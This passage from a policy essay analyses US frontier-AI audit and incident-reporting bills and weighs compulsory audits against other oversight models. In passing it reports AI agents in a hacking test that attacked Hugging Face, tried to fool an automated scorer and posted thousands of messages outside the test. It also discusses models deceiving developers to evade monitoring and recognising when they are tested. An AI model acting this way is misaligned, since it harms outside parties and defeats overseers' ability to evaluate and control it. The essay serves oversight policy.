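The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to a full system of oversight. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the Act's tiers. A "large" developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would have continuing access to unredacted records and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend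 a model's development, release or internal use.

The licensed body would have to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Researchers have no agreed way to estimate that chance, so two competent bodies could easily reach opposite verdicts. The test would also weigh benefits that go largely to the company and its customers against a risk that falls on everyone.

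The bill does give these bodies a reason to be strict. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a body could lose its licence, and therefore its whole business, if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, risked losing clients by being honest. Verifiers would probably respond to the bill with long lists of recommendations, including some meant mainly to protect themselves.

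As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In her summary, Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. In November she published a new outline that would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text that matched it. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, rejects a federal limit on how strict state rules can be and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

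The two bills would also need reconciling, because the FRONTIER Act makes Commerce's emergency orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, which conflicts with the power the Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

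California may again be the first to act. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Much depends on how a law defines an incident. Illinois recognises four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
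2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and no estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill, not to make models deceive their developer. A court could rule either way. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition, so California, where OpenAI is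 based, may not have required the company to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

The Kill Switch Act, oddly, would probably not cover the attack that helped to prompt it. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The testing exclusion would also apply to the Anthropic and Meta incidents, which took place during tests.

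Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and they would have a reason to test less hard if they had to report every success. A narrower rule could exempt whatever stays inside the test environment and require a report once an agent affects somebody outside it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this by counting any loss of control as an incident, even without death or injury, although its definitions don't explain what loss of control means. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

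Reporting is only a start. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, points out that serious testing and training incidents are hard for lawmakers to address when they pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would not apply to such incidents.

The Senate's inquiries show how little outsiders can currently compel. In September Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information, and why it had supplied data for such a short period. He also asked how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had reportedly posted on an abandoned German website. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* gives a deadline of 24 September, but a senator's letter creates no legal duty to answer. Blumenthal concluded that audits should be compulsory. He and the Republican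 Josh Hawley had already proposed that developers submit information about advanced systems to the Department of Energy before deploying them.

### The arguments over compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits mostly start from the conflict of interest developers face when they assess their own systems. The European think tank interface compares internal assessment to writing and grading your own exam. It notes that the EU requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and that it also required them for very large online platforms when auditing such platforms was a new business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results just because it trusts the institutions behind them.

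Compulsory audits would also make companies easier to compare, because a company would no longer look worse merely for being more open. But the audits would have to measure similar things. For that purpose, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes shared foundations for evaluation. The Illinois audit does not measure similar things across companies, because it measures each company against that company's own framework.

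The most serious objection to compulsory audits is that nobody yet knows how to do the evaluations well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest, but says that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

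How much this objection matters depends on the audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without a mature science of AI evaluation, but would need one to certify that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The objection is therefore a good reason to begin with audits like the one in Illinois, and a much stronger argument against the FRONTIER Act's second tier than against its first.

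There may also be too few auditors. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit these systems work for the regulated companies. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that no institution has yet done such evaluation at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depended on unstated prerequisites.

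A legal deadline would give people a reason to train as auditors and found audit firms. Illinois allows almost 18 months between signature and the first audits, while the FRONTIER Act would allow a year from enactment. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so only a modest number of auditors is required. It is less clear who would pay to develop the auditors' methods in the meantime. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls current funding for assessments unsustainable.

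Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), and stresses that it must be secure. METR's own breaches show that the concern is reasonable. Illinois lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the premises, and it exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. The remaining risk seems acceptable for a compliance audit, which needs minutes and test logs more often than the model's weights.

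Cost was a prominent objection to SB 1047, which investors such as Andreessen Horowitz argued would burden start-ups. That objection is much weaker against the newer laws, whose audit requirements begin at $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. Delaying a release could cost a large company far more than an auditor's fee, but a yearly audit of the whole company need not delay any particular release.

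Newsom's worry about false security still applies now that the laws have changed. If a company advertises that it passed an independent audit, many people will take that to mean its models are safe. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, which helps careful readers. Lawmakers could also require every published summary to list what the audit did not examine.

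Finally, the companies might capture the system. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished White House framework favours the big companies that have read it, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) that OpenAI had endorsed compulsory federal audits. Some people will see this as an incumbent welcoming rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. But smaller rivals fall below the thresholds, so the greater danger is probably that auditors will grow too close to their clients.

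The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like accounting firms, a comparison that supports this concern. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from other services to the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted such side work and created a public board to inspect auditors. The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these protections by licensing verifiers and requiring a yearly federal report on whether they remain independent, but Illinois has no equivalent.

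### Five ways to organise oversight

Compulsory audits are only one of the options, and each addresses different assumptions in the step from "passed our tests" to "safe to deploy".

| Option | Assumption it addresses best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | The developer reports its results fully | Nobody checks that the results are right |
| Audits by licensed private bodies | The developer judges its results soundly, including for internal use | A model may recognise an auditor's tests too |
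| Government testing | Tests reveal what the model can do | It usually comes late, and on the developer's terms |
| Approval before release | The developer's commercial interests don't decide the release | Harm can begin inside the company |
| Accident investigator with legal powers | The test environment holds | Something has to go wrong first |

Government testers have an advantage over private auditors in tests related to weapons and hacking, because they can use classified knowledge. They do not have this advantage in tests of conduct, because a model may recognise that it is being tested whoever runs the test.

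Requiring approval before release would be the strongest check on a developer's judgement, because the company would have to convince someone with no stake in the launch. Tech Policy Press cites the clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires. Unlike a drug in a trial, however, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. An agency that demanded firm evidence of very low failure rates would approve almost nothing, while one that accepted the evidence developers can supply today would be approving models based on the same uncertain results. Approval before release would also come too late for a research prototype that nobody plans to sell.

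An accident investigator would suit the events of 2026 better. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes independently of the agency that certifies aircraft. It can subpoena records and testimony, and it publishes its findings, but it issues recommendations instead of rules. A similar body could have demanded OpenAI's logs from May and June and asked to rerun the research model, which Wijk and colleagues could not do. It would choose its own questions and the period to examine. It would also see incidents from every company, so it might recognise a pattern that each company had taken for bad luck, such as a faulty set-up from a shared supplier.

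Such a body would need a legal duty on companies to report testing incidents, or it would depend on them to volunteer their failures. The body would also do the most to offset the small size of test samples. If leading developers also had to report serious failures in everyday use, the investigator could draw on far more runs than any laboratory can carry out. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act would create such a body.
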